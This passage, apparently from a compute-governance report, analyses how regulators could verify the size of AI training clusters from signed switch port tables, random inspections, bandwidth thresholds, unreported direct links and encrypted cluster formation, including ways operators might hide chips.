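An operator could also replace 210 switches far more easily than 10,000 chips, which matters if the existing hardware can't be upgraded. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that adding these features later might be impossible. He also suggests that if large-scale training on consumer GPUs becomes practical, governments might regulate the high-capacity switches needed to connect them. The argument for relying on the network is strong in that case, because the verifier would have no suitable root of trust in the chips.

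The work of keeping the records up to date is harder to compare. A cluster has fewer switches to replace than chips, but the number of links grows with the number of chips. A non-blocking network has one link per chip at each tier, and a multi-plane network repeats this in every plane. The eight-plane network for 131,072 chips would therefore have about 2.1 million links, though several can share a cable.

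Links also change state all the time. Khashab and colleagues report that many cables in new clusters malfunction, for example because of dusty connectors, and that operators disable the faulty links. Araujo and colleagues leave unreliable links in service during repairs and note that a technician fixing one link can disturb those next to it. A verifier who compares weekly topology reports would find many harmless differences, and having fewer switches would not reduce the number of differences.

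### What one compromised switch can hide

Each switch also matters more to the verifier than each chip. Falsifying one chip's report conceals only that chip's activity, but a leaf switch with 144 ports has 72 chips below it, and an operator who gains control of its reporting software can remove all 72 from the topology report. The operator would need to compromise 70 leaf switches to hide 5,000 chips this way, but would have to tamper with all 5,000 chips to falsify their usage meters.

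O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator who can compromise a few devices could use them as a bridge to pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. This could cost much less than defeating a mechanism that requires tampering with every device. A verifier would therefore have to protect each switch better than it would have to protect each chip, which offsets part of the saving from having fewer switches than chips.

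Multi-plane networks make chips harder to hide because each chip normally connects to four or eight leaf switches. To hide a chip completely, the operator would need a compromised switch in every plane the chip uses. The operator could avoid this by connecting the hidden chips to only one plane, but they would have a quarter or an eighth of the usual bandwidth. A 512-port leaf switch has 256 ports for chips, so a single compromised switch could then hide as many as 256 chips.

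### Inspecting a sample of chips

The case for switches looks weaker if the verifier doesn't try to inspect every chip. A large training run uses many chips, and Shavit's proposal is based on the observation that inspectors need to find only one of them.

Suppose a list contains N chips, of which m are in violation, for instance because the operator has tampered with their usage meters. The verifier chooses s chips at random and inspects them. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s chips from N, and C(N − m, s) of these contain no chip in violation. The probability of finding at least one is

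P = 1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s)

If 1% of the chips are in violation, a verifier must inspect 258 random chips out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000, or 299 out of a million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The total hardly matters because each random choice has about a 99% chance of missing, so 300 choices have about a 5% chance of all missing (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the number of inspections needed is 3 divided by the share of chips in violation.

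Sampling helps much less with switches than with chips. Two compromised leaf switches can hide up to 144 chips, which is roughly comparable to hiding 1% of 10,000 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, inspectors would have to examine 163 of the 210 switches, compared with 294 chips. Sampling therefore reduces the advantage of inspecting switches from nearly fifty to one to less than two to one.

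Small violations remain hard to find among the chips. If only ten chips in 10,000 are in violation, the same 95% chance takes about 2,600 inspections. The calculation also assumes that inspecting a chip in violation always reveals the violation. If inspection reveals it only half the time, the verifier needs roughly twice as many inspections. The verifier also has to choose the chips at random and give the operator no time to repair or exchange them.

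Shavit's own calculation is more elaborate because his inspectors look for traces of a particular training run. Firmware on each chip would record a fingerprint of the model's parameters at random times. One fingerprint from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it, as long as the verifier could match it to a trustworthy record of the training, a problem Shavit leaves open. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

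s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the number of operations in the run, and a is the number of operations each chip performs per day. The run lasts T days and the operator owns C chips, so the run needs H/aT chips, or a share H/aTC of the total. Each chip records f fingerprints per day on average, so the factor with the exponential is the chance that it has recorded at least one during a monitoring period of Tₘ days. The final fraction divides the inspections among all the periods in the run.

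A run of about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 314 H100 chips working at full theoretical speed for a year. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end, Shavit calculates 771 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips and about 77,200 for an owner of 10 million. The number of inspections grows with the total here because a run of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a larger stock. Larger runs are easier to catch, and one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would require only 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips.

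An operator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more opportunities to select each one. Shavit estimates that the operator's chance of evasion would rise by less than 5%. Collusion is a more serious problem, because several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run. He proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's entire stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, he estimates that this would require 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

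### A list to sample from

All these calculations assume a complete list of chips, but in the example cluster the 5,000 concealed chips are not on the list. If every declared chip follows the rules, m is zero and the probability of detection is also zero, however many chips the inspectors open.

Shavit would start the list at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the level of miniaturisation used for efficient AI training. An international consortium could count the chips leaving these factories, track them to their buyers and record each chip's identifier in a directory of owners. Random inspections would also test the directory, since an owner who had secretly resold a chip could not show it to the inspectors. Chips sold before the system began would be hard to add, and governments may not be able to locate them.

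A directory of owners also doesn't show which chips work together. Shavit considers exempting some chips from monitoring if their connections are too limited for large-scale training, but leaves open how a verifier would check those connections.

Switches could help with both problems. Their port lists don't depend on sales records or on the operator's declaration, and a verifier can sample ports as well as chips. An inspector would follow the cable from a randomly chosen port and identify the device at the other end, whatever name it had reported to the switch. If all 15,000 chips are connected to switches with accurate port lists, with one port per chip, a third of the ports connected to chips lead to undeclared chips. Following the cables from eight of those ports, chosen at random, would give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

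## How cluster size is read from the network

Switches and network cards detect only their direct neighbours, as O'Gara and colleagues note, so a leaf switch with 72 chips below it has no record of the other 9,928 in the example cluster. To measure the whole cluster, a verifier has to combine the switches' port lists into one map, work out how many chips it contains, and decide which of them belong together.

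### Joining the port lists

InfiniBand networks already map their own devices and links, because they can't route traffic without doing so. A program called the subnet manager, which runs on a switch or a server, first reads the identifier and number of ports of the device it runs on. It then sends a query through each active port to the device at the other end, and repeats this from each device it finds until no new ones answer. A fabric manager does similar work for NVLink. Ethernet switches can route without a central map, but a controller, a program that manages many switches, can build one from the neighbour tables they collect through LLDP. If leaf switch 7 lists spine switch 3 on one of its ports, and spine switch 3 lists leaf switch 7 in return, the two entries describe the same cable.

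The verifier should match the signed tables itself instead of accepting a finished map, because the operator could edit the map. Every cable between two switches appears in both switches' tables, so if the operator removes it from one, the two tables will not match.

If one leaf switch's table is missing, the spine switches' tables still show the leaf and its 72 uplinks, but nothing records where its other 72 ports lead. A missing spine table loses less information, because the leaf switches record the other end of every cable that joins them to the spine. In both cases, some ports may not appear in any other table, and one of them could lead to another switch that connects a whole hall of chips. The verifier then can't put an upper limit on the number of chips beyond that port.

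Some entries in an operator's map may not come from the devices. NVIDIA's *P2P File* describes the workbook that gives the company's cable-checking tool the layout of a cluster. The tool can't install its reporting program on servers in an InfiniBand network, so the operator has to list those servers before the tool can detect their links. For the NVLink connections inside a GB200 or GB300 rack, the tool looks up the rack type and fills in the links from a template. An optional sheet covers cables that run through patch panels, which are passive and can't report anything. This is adequate for finding miswired cables, but a verifier would have to separate what a device detected from what someone typed in.

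### From ports to chips

With a complete map, the number of chips follows from the number of ports:

chips = (P − 2L − S) / p

P is the number of switch ports in use. L is the number of links between switches, each of which uses two ports. S is the number of ports that lead to storage and to servers without AI chips, and p is the number of ports per chip.

Take a hall with 1,024 chips and 128 other machines, each with one port at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). It has 36 leaf switches and 32 spine switches, all with 64 ports. Each leaf has 32 ports for machines and one link to every spine. The leaves use all of their 2,304 ports, and each spine uses 36, or 1,152 in total. P is therefore 3,456 and L is 1,152:

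chips = (3,456 − 2 × 1,152 − 128) / 1 = 1,024

The switches can supply P and L but not S reliably, because servers can report false names. A cautious verifier would set S to zero, start from 1,152 chips, and make the operator prove each of the 128 exceptions.

The number of ports per chip can distort the count much more. Depending on the wiring, 1,024 switch ports can serve from 256 to 8,192 chips.

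| How chips connect to the 1,024 ports | Chips |
|---|---|
| One chip per port | 1,024 |
| Two chips per port, through splitter cables | 2,048 |
| Four ports per chip, one in each of four planes | 256 |
| Eight chips behind one card with one port | 8,192 |

Split ports are the easiest of these to handle, provided the table lists each part separately. NVIDIA's Ethernet example lists two parts of a split port as "swp1s0" and "swp1s1". A verifier who counted physical sockets instead would find only half the chips in the table's second row.

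In a network with four planes, dividing the number of ports by four gives the number of chips only if every chip connects to all four planes. An operator could declare 1,024 chips with four ports each, or 4,096 ports in all, but use those ports to connect 512 chips with four ports each and 2,048 chips with one each, for a total of 2,560 chips. The verifier can detect this by counting distinct network cards instead, as long as all the ports on a card share an identifier. Each card then counts once, however many planes it appears in.

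A verifier cannot tell from a switch's port table how many chips share a network card. DeepSeek's older cluster had one network port for every eight GPUs, and its port tables would have looked the same with one GPU per server. To count the chips, the verifier needs evidence from inside the server, such as an inspection or reports from the chips. An operator who hides chips this way loses speed, because the chips share the card's bandwidth.

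### Two definitions of size

Even a correct count doesn't show how many chips form one cluster. If the operator builds a second hall identical to the first and connects each of the 32 spine switches to its counterpart with an 800 Gb/s link, the two halls' combined 2,048 chips could be counted as either one cluster or two.

Under one definition, a cluster is every chip that the verifier can reach by following links from a given starting point, which graph theorists call a connected component. By this definition, the two halls form one cluster of 2,048 chips, and they still would if only one cable connected them.

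In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require companies to report large clusters. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) uses this definition with a minimum link speed. It covers "a set of machines transitively connected by data center networking" of more than 300 Gb/s, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. "Transitively" means that if A connects to B and B to C, A counts as connected to C. The cluster must also have a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, according to the law firm WSGR. That is about 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, so the example halls would be far too small to require reporting.

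The speed threshold is a policy choice. The executive order behind the proposal used 100 Gb/s, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024). How the threshold applies may matter more than its value. If it applies to each link separately, the 32 links of 800 Gb/s join the halls into one cluster. An operator could replace them with 256 links of 100 Gb/s, keeping the same total capacity, and the halls would count as two clusters. A per-link threshold would miss even more in multi-plane networks. A card that splits 800 Gb/s into four 200 Gb/s ports has no link above 300 Gb/s, so its chips wouldn't count as connected to any other server.

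A second definition avoids this problem by adding up the capacity of all the links. The verifier divides a group of chips into two equal halves, works out how much data can pass between them, and divides by the number of chips in one half. The group counts as one cluster if the result is above a set rate for every even split:

rate(G) = min over A of C(A, G∖A) / (n/2)

G is a group of n chips, A is any half of it, and C is the most data per second that can pass from A to the other half. C equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal would separate the halves. A group of 2,048 chips can be split in half in more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to check. But the bottlenecks in a leaf-spine network are usually easy to find, because they lie between tiers or between buildings.

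Here the weakest split runs between the halls:

32 × 800 Gb/s = 25,600 Gb/s

25,600 Gb/s / 1,024 chips = 25 Gb/s per chip

Between halls, each chip gets 25 Gb/s, a sixteenth of its port speed. Each hall's network is non-blocking, so any even split of the chips within a hall allows the full 400 Gb/s per chip. With a threshold of 10 Gb/s, the halls together count as one cluster of 2,048 chips. With a threshold of 100 Gb/s, the full group fails the test but each hall passes, so each hall counts as a separate cluster.

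Even under the higher threshold, the operator could use more than 1,024 chips. The links between the halls could give 256 chips in the second hall 100 Gb/s each, so those chips could work with the whole first hall at the required rate. Testing only even splits is also too lenient, because one hall plus 700 chips from the other would pass at 100 Gb/s. Any even split of that group also cuts through the well-connected first hall. A rule would need to test uneven splits too, dividing the bandwidth across each split by the number of chips on the smaller side.

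Halls can still train a model together when the link between them runs at a sixteenth of port speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses figures from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Groups of 128 chips each held a copy of the model and took about 6.2 seconds per training step. Each hall could hold eight such groups. At two bytes per parameter, a gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes. If each hall averages its own gradients first, the halls need to exchange only one gradient in each direction. At 25,600 Gb/s, or 3,200 gigabytes per second, that takes about a quarter of a second and lengthens the step by around 4%.

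A threshold close to port speed would therefore classify the halls as two clusters, even though they could train a very large model together with little delay. The threshold has to reflect the bandwidth that training needs, which is much less than the ports can carry and even lower with low-communication training.

### Cables and software partitions

Both definitions so far measure physical connections, but operators can also divide a network in software. InfiniBand does this with partition keys, and Ethernet has several methods, including virtual networks called VLANs. Devices in different partitions can't exchange ordinary data even when they are physically connected. If a cloud company used partitions to separate thirty customers with 500 chips each, its network would count as one cluster of 15,000 chips by physical connection but thirty clusters of 500 by partition.

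The physical map is the better measure of what the operator could do, because an administrator can merge partitions in minutes. To know what the operator did, the verifier needs the partition settings for the whole period. If the settings were only reported weekly, the operator could merge the partitions after one report and restore them before the next.

The verifier could instead send challenges at random times. If the partitions are merged for a fraction f of the time, n challenges all miss the merger with probability

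(1 − f)ⁿ

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If an operator merges the partitions for 8 hours a day, one random challenge a day would almost certainly detect it within two weeks, since the chance of missing 14 times is about 0.3%. If the merger lasts only 6 hours in a 25-day training run, the partitions are merged 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection takes 299 challenges, or 12 a day. Each switch would also have to answer within seconds, before the operator could restore the partitions.

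The switch could report less often if it extended a TPM register each time its partition settings changed. A daily or weekly quote, together with the log, would then cover every change since the previous quote. Restarting the switch clears the register, but a TPM 2.0 quote also contains a count of resets, which would reveal the restart. As with port tables, the verifier would need reference values for the software that reports the changes.

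Physical connections change more slowly, but sometimes only slightly. Laying cables between two halls takes planning and labour, but plugging in cables already laid takes minutes. An administrator can also disable a port and leave its cable in place, which removes the link from the neighbour table even though one command would restore the link. Topology reports should therefore include disabled ports that have a cable or optical module plugged in, and switches should record link changes the same way as partition changes.

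### Rules that limit cluster size

Measuring a cluster's size could support a reporting duty, as in the US proposal, or a limit on size. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed one such limit, the "fixed set", in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer or operator assembles chips into a pod. Each chip can communicate at high speed with the others in its pod, but only very slowly with anything outside. A root of trust protects the arrangement, and chips stop working if they detect changed firmware or an added chip.

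O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. This suits clusters that grow or need replacement parts better than a fixed set does, but an operator who gained control of the update process could raise the cap.

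Limiting how many other chips each chip can communicate with doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. Chips can average their gradients in a ring, where each one sends data to the next chip and receives data from the previous one. Ten thousand chips could train together this way, although each communicates with only two others. A cap on cluster size would have to count every chip in the group that is connected directly or through other chips.

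*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that communicate slowly by default. To form a fast cluster, the chips must all agree on a list of members and check that their combined computing speed is below a limit. Traffic to chips outside the cluster stays slow, except for data such as backups that only the same cluster can decrypt. Clusters below the limit would be exempt from stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues would set the limit low enough that many exempt clusters combined couldn't produce a model large enough to fall under those rules. They see little point in setting it below the size of cluster that anyone could build from unregulated chips.

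These designs need chips with new functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting bandwidth with networking equipment instead, which could work with chips already in use. Pods of 128 chips would keep their fast internal connections, typically 400 gigabits per second or more, while a special device limited each pod's outside traffic to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras would check the equipment without access to the operator's code or data.

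The limit depends on training a model taking far more bandwidth than running one. The paper estimates that a pod that only answers users' requests receives and sends about 85 kilobytes of text per second. A pod in ordinary training exchanges gradients at 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. To allow for low-communication training, the paper divides the training figure by 10,000, which gives 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second is still only about a hundredth of that. The paper presents these figures as illustrative and calls the 10,000-fold adjustment a large source of error.

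The same limit would make ordinary work impractical, because loading the full Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The paper therefore suggests switching to high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Petrie and colleagues instead suggest limiting average traffic over several days. But loading the model's 810 gigabytes every 48 hours averages 4.7 megabytes per second. If the rule restricted only the average, an operator could send data continuously at that rate, which is more than a third of the rate the first paper considers enough for distributed training. A rule would have to restrict when the fast transfers happen as well as how much data they carry.

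*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares limits on a facility's network with limits built into chips. Network limits are faster to introduce but require continuous oversight of the site, while chip limits would probably be more robust but take years to develop. Neither kind would stop an operator from splitting a large computation into parts that each fit in a permitted cluster. The paper recommends using such limits only alongside methods that track total computation over time.

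### Proving a minimum and proving a maximum

Each of these limits requires the verifier to show that a cluster contains at most a certain number of chips, but topology reports are much better at showing that it contains at least a certain number.

Suppose an operator claims to have 10,000 connected chips. If authenticated port lists, together with evidence from inside the servers, show 10,001, the claim is false. The verifier doesn't need a complete map to establish this, because missing tables can only make the true number larger. If the lists show exactly 10,000, the claim may be true, or another 5,000 chips may be behind a switch that sent no table, share network cards with declared chips, or use links that appear in no switch's table. The verifier would have to rule out all three possibilities to confirm the claim.

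A regulator can often determine a cluster's minimum size from its network, which is enough if the regulator suspects that a company has exceeded a reporting threshold. The network alone can't establish the maximum size, so it isn't enough for a state that wants assurance that a rival has stayed below a cap.

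## Connections that no managed switch reports

A managed switch can report only the links that end at its own ports. A link that doesn't end at any managed switch appears in no switch's table, so a verifier who relies on the tables may underestimate a cluster's size or mistake one large cluster for two small ones.

A direct-attach cable is a short length of copper with a connector fixed to each end. The name describes this construction, not whether the cable connects to a switch. Many of these cables run from a server's network card to the leaf switch in the same rack, and the switch lists that link like any other. The same type of cable can also join two servers' network cards, or two chips. No switch has a port on such a link, so only the devices at its two ends can report it.

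Copper limits how far these links can reach. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei network that uses plain copper cables for about 1 metre, copper cables with built-in electronics for about 10 metres, and optical fibre for 100 metres or more. An unreported copper cable therefore joins machines in the same rack or row, but an unreported fibre could lead to another building.

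### Clusters that need few switches

Direct links between chips, with no switch in the path, are common, and in several designs they provide most of a chip's bandwidth. Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gb/s each. According to Intel, 21 of them connect the chip directly to the seven others in its server, three ports to each, and the other three connect to leaf switches. A leaf switch has no record of the 21 direct links. The number of ports on the switch also doesn't match the number of chips, because Intel's reference design combines the outward ports of eight chips into six ports of 800 Gb/s.

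*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes two systems that connect NVIDIA chips in different ways. In a GB300 NVL72 rack, each of the 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink ports, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so all traffic between GPUs passes through a switch. In Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, the four chips in each node connect directly to each other without a switch, at 1.2 Tb/s between each pair. Each chip also has a 200 Gb/s network card for traffic to other nodes.

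Google builds much larger groups this way from its own AI chips, called TPUs. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a supercomputer of 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Each rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and circuit boards and passive copper cables link every chip to its neighbours in the cube. From the six faces of each cube, 96 optical fibres run to 48 optical circuit switches, which join the cubes together. Each link between cubes has two ends, so the 96 fibres amount to 48 links per cube, compared with 144 links inside it. Three quarters of the links between chips therefore do not pass through a switch. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same arrangement for every generation from TPU v4 to TPU 8t.

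Huawei's UB-Mesh also has 64 chips in a rack, on eight boards of eight. Each chip links directly to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards, which makes 448 directly linked pairs. Every chip can also forward traffic for the others, so the chips do much of the switching.

| Design | Chips joined directly | Share that avoids every switch |
|---|---|---|
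| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | None | 0% of the links between GPUs in the rack |
| Google TPU v4 | 64 in a rack | 75% of the links between chips |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 8 in a server | 87.5% of each chip's ports |
| Alps | 4 in a node | 95% of each chip's bandwidth to other chips |
| Huawei UB-Mesh | 64 in a rack | Not published |

The percentages are calculated from the published numbers of ports and links. For UB-Mesh, Liao and colleagues estimate only that short passive copper cables make up 86.7% of all cables. That suggests most links avoid switches, but it isn't the same measure.

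Designers choose direct links to save money. In Huawei's analysis of a 2-trillion-parameter model, about 97% of the traffic came from splitting the model in ways that usually involve 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Short cables can carry this traffic without expensive switches and optical modules. Liao and colleagues calculate that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches than a conventional non-blocking network, and in their simulations it trains models at most 7% more slowly.

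Such links are part of the manufacturer's fixed layout, so a verifier has no reason to treat them as suspicious, but they change which devices are worth attesting. UB-Mesh connects its racks through small switches, with 72 switches and 64 chips in each rack, so attesting every switch would mean checking more devices than attesting every chip. In a TPU cube, each chip has at most six neighbours. If every chip signed a list of its neighbours, the lists would cover every link, including the three quarters that no switch can report.

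The optical circuit switches can supply part of the map. Tiny mirrors inside them steer light from one fibre to another, and the signal isn't converted to electricity until it reaches the destination tray, so the switch can't read an address or check a certificate. Its control software has a record of which fibres the mirrors connect, so signed records from 48 switches could show how 64 racks are joined. The verifier would still have to find out what is at the far end of each fibre, and would need a record of every change because the mirrors can rearrange the network in milliseconds.

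### Other routes around the switches

In a conventional cluster with leaf and spine switches, data can still travel by routes that the switches do not report. These routes differ in speed and in who could detect them.

| Route | Typical bandwidth | Trace in an attested switch | Other ways to detect it | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable between two servers | Full speed of the network cards | None | Reports from either network card, inspection | Very small clusters, pairs of backup servers |
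| Unmanaged switch | Usually 1 to 10 Gb/s per port | Sometimes several addresses on one port | Inspection | Offices, laboratories, sensors |
| Passive optical panel | Full speed of the fibre | The device beyond the panel, not the panel | Inspection | Keeping cables orderly |
| Host processor | Well below the chips' direct links | Only if the data later passes through that switch | Traffic counters on the chip | Loading data, saving copies of a model |
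| Storage or management network | From 1 Gb/s to hundreds of Gb/s per server | Complete if the verifier includes these switches | Traffic counters, inspection | Nearly every data centre |

Suppose several servers share an unmanaged Ethernet switch that is plugged into one port of an attested switch. The attested switch can report that the port is active and how fast it runs. It may be able to report more, depending on what arrives through the port.

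LLDP announcements often don't help, because under the standard, switches shouldn't forward them. If the unmanaged switch complies, the attested switch has an active port with no listed neighbour, which the verifier should ask about. Some simple switches forward the announcements anyway, and then several neighbours appear on one port.

The attested switch's address table is usually more informative. An Ethernet switch that forwards by hardware address records the source address of the traffic arriving at each port, so three servers that send data through the shared port normally produce three addresses. Three virtual machines on one server could produce the same result. A single address doesn't prove that there is only one machine, because a server can relay traffic for others under its own address. If two devices exchange data only with each other through the unmanaged switch, their traffic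 doesn't have to pass through the attested switch.

Authenticated links help with part of this problem. If a port on the attested switch requires MACsec, the switch discards traffic from any device without a valid key. However, unapproved devices can still communicate with each other over connections that don't pass through the switch.

Switches are harder to hide on an InfiniBand network. A switch can't forward ordinary traffic until a subnet manager has configured it, so even a switch without its own processor appears on the subnet manager's map. Such a switch has no operating system that could sign a report, however, so the verifier has to rely on the device that runs the subnet manager. A separate InfiniBand network with its own subnet manager wouldn't appear on the map.

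A typical unmanaged switch has slow ports, which limit what an operator could do with it. Data-centre switches that run at 400 Gb/s can generally be managed, but if the operator leaves one out of the reports, the connections through it also go unreported, and they run at full speed.

If a **passive patch panel** sits between a server and an attested switch, the switch lists the server as if it were directly connected. The verifier loses no information in that case, but someone can change the connection in minutes by moving a plug. A panel can also join two servers directly, and then the link is missing from every switch's table. Optical modules can measure how much light arrives, and each extra connector reduces it slightly, but dust does too, so this is a poor way to find panels.

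**The host processor.** Chips can exchange data through the server's main processor instead of their direct links. O'Gara and colleagues list this as a way around limits on chip-to-chip connections, but expect it to slow training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the bandwidth of an H100 as 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, about seven times the 128 it gives for PCIe. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) measured a related loss in older servers, where bandwidth halved when data between servers had to pass through the main processor, because outgoing and incoming data shared one connection to it.

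An inspector might find nothing unusual, since every server already has the necessary parts. The chip could detect this data more easily, because all of it passes through the chip's PCIe connection. O'Gara and colleagues list PCIe traffic among the quantities a chip could meter. They also suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a deterrent, although that could slow legitimate work too.

**Storage and management networks.** Petrie and Aarne describe three networks in a modern AI data centre. The back-end network connects the chips to each other, a front-end network with its own switches connects to the internet and storage, and a management network monitors the hardware. A verifier who collects reports only from the back-end switches gets no information about the other two networks.

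Storage networks can be fast enough for training. If the storage card in each DeepSeek server is as fast as each of the eight training cards, the storage network has an eighth of the training network's bandwidth. The two halls of 1,024 chips in the earlier example needed only a sixteenth to train a very large model together with about 4% delay.

Even a slow management network could support some kinds of training across two halls. Suppose each of the 128 servers in one hall could send 1 Gb/s to the other, or 16 gigabytes per second in total. Exchanging a gradient of 810 gigabytes would take about 51 seconds, while a training step takes 6.2 seconds, so ordinary training across the halls would be impractical. But if the halls used low-communication training and exchanged updates once every 100 steps, the exchange would add only about 8% to the training time. The obvious remedy is to require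 reports from the storage and management switches as well, which means attesting more devices. For traffic that leaves the site, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps on the data centre's outside link.

Physical inspection is the main defence against links that leave no electronic record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for random inspections and cameras to detect changes in the cabling, and for supply-chain monitoring so that nobody can pass off a fast cable as an approved slow one. Fibres that run into walls need a different check, and Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's design information verification to help ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors would have to follow a great many cables unless the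 verifier first narrowed the search through port accounting, which requires an explanation for every data port on every attested device.

### A few devices as a bridge

An operator could combine two clusters that it reports as separate without hiding thousands of links. A few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients from one cluster to the other, a kind of bridge that O'Gara and colleagues warn about.

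A few devices are enough to bridge the clusters because an averaged gradient is the same size whether 1,000 chips contributed to it or 100,000. The traffic across the bridge therefore depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips in each cluster. For the 810-gigabyte gradient, 32 devices with 400 Gb/s each could complete an exchange in about half a second, lengthening a 6.2-second step by 8%.

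Random inspection works poorly against such a small group. If 32 devices among 10,000 form the bridge, inspectors need to examine about 890 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A bridge also suits the kind of operator a domestic regulator would face. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under random inspection to limit tampering that is hard to hide to a few devices it could plausibly report as lost.

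How difficult the bridge is to build depends on what the verifier attests. If the verifier relies on switch reports, the operator can use a server with a second, unreported network connection, without falsifying any signature. The switches in each cluster accurately report the server's connection to their own network, but no report links the two connections. If the chips block data exchange with undeclared partners, the operator has to defeat the protection on some of the chips. This requires about as many devices, but each one could be much harder to compromise.

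### Chips that encrypt their links

Encryption lets a chip refuse undeclared partners without any information about the cabling. Each chip encrypts everything it sends, and only declared partners receive the key. An operator can still run an extra cable to an undeclared chip, but that chip can't decrypt the data it receives. Anything it sends back lacks a valid authentication code, so the declared chip rejects it.

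Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for this, called encrypted cluster formation, as part of a design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). In that design, every AI chip has a guarantee processor, a small security processor that checks whether the chip is being used according to agreed rules. A group of chips would form a cluster as follows.

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives a unique identifier for each device.
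2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its own chip needs to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. In one version, it asks an outside governance system for permission and receives the keys with a certificate of approval, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth. In the other, it finds the keys in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
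5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each approved recipient, using that recipient's public key, and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its private key. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and communication can begin.

In the selective reporting example, an operator that declares 10,000 chips gets a cluster of 10,000, because the other 5,000 never receive a key. To use all 15,000 together, it has to declare them all. This gives the verifier the true count only if the chips need outside approval in step 3, because with local tables the operator could declare 15,000 chips to the devices and 10,000 to the regulator. Outside approval also solves the problem of chips arranged in a ring, where each one sends data to a single partner,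 because the governance system receives every request and can join them into one map.

The undeclared chips could still form a cluster of their own. Encryption separates them from the declared ones but doesn't reveal that they exist.

### The hardware this needs

The guarantee processor has to control every route into and out of the chip, or the operator could use one it doesn't cover. Petrie and Aarne therefore place a component they call an interlock on the chip's only data path. The interlock needs encryption circuits fast enough to keep up with the traffic, and a secure enclosure protects it and the chip from tampering.

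They estimate the cost of encryption from the number of operations it takes:

share of computing power = (bytes per second × operations per byte) / operations per second

For an H100's NVLink traffic, with about 75 operations per byte, this gives

(9 × 10¹¹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting the PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better.

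A lower-overhead variant authenticates only a random sample of the data and encrypts none of it. That would be a serious weakness against hidden cables, because an undeclared chip could read the declared chips' gradients, and the operator would risk detection only when that chip sent something back.

Building the interlock into new chips would take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A modified network card could arrive sooner and might fit existing servers. But the card would encrypt only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes traffic over NVLink and over the direct links in a Gaudi server or a TPU cube.

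Encryption also doesn't remove the bridging problem. A compromised chip inside the declared cluster holds the keys to decrypt its partners' data and could pass that data on. Petrie and Aarne's design makes this somewhat worse. AI chips often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who extracts that key from one recipient can read everything the sender transmits and forge messages in its name. Occasionally signing messages with the sender's private key would make forgery harder but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading them.

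Switches can't always be left out of the scheme either. Some add up gradients as the data passes through, which reduces traffic, and they can't do that with encrypted numbers. Petrie and Aarne would give these switches their own FlexHEG hardware, so the verifier would again have to trust switches as well as chips.

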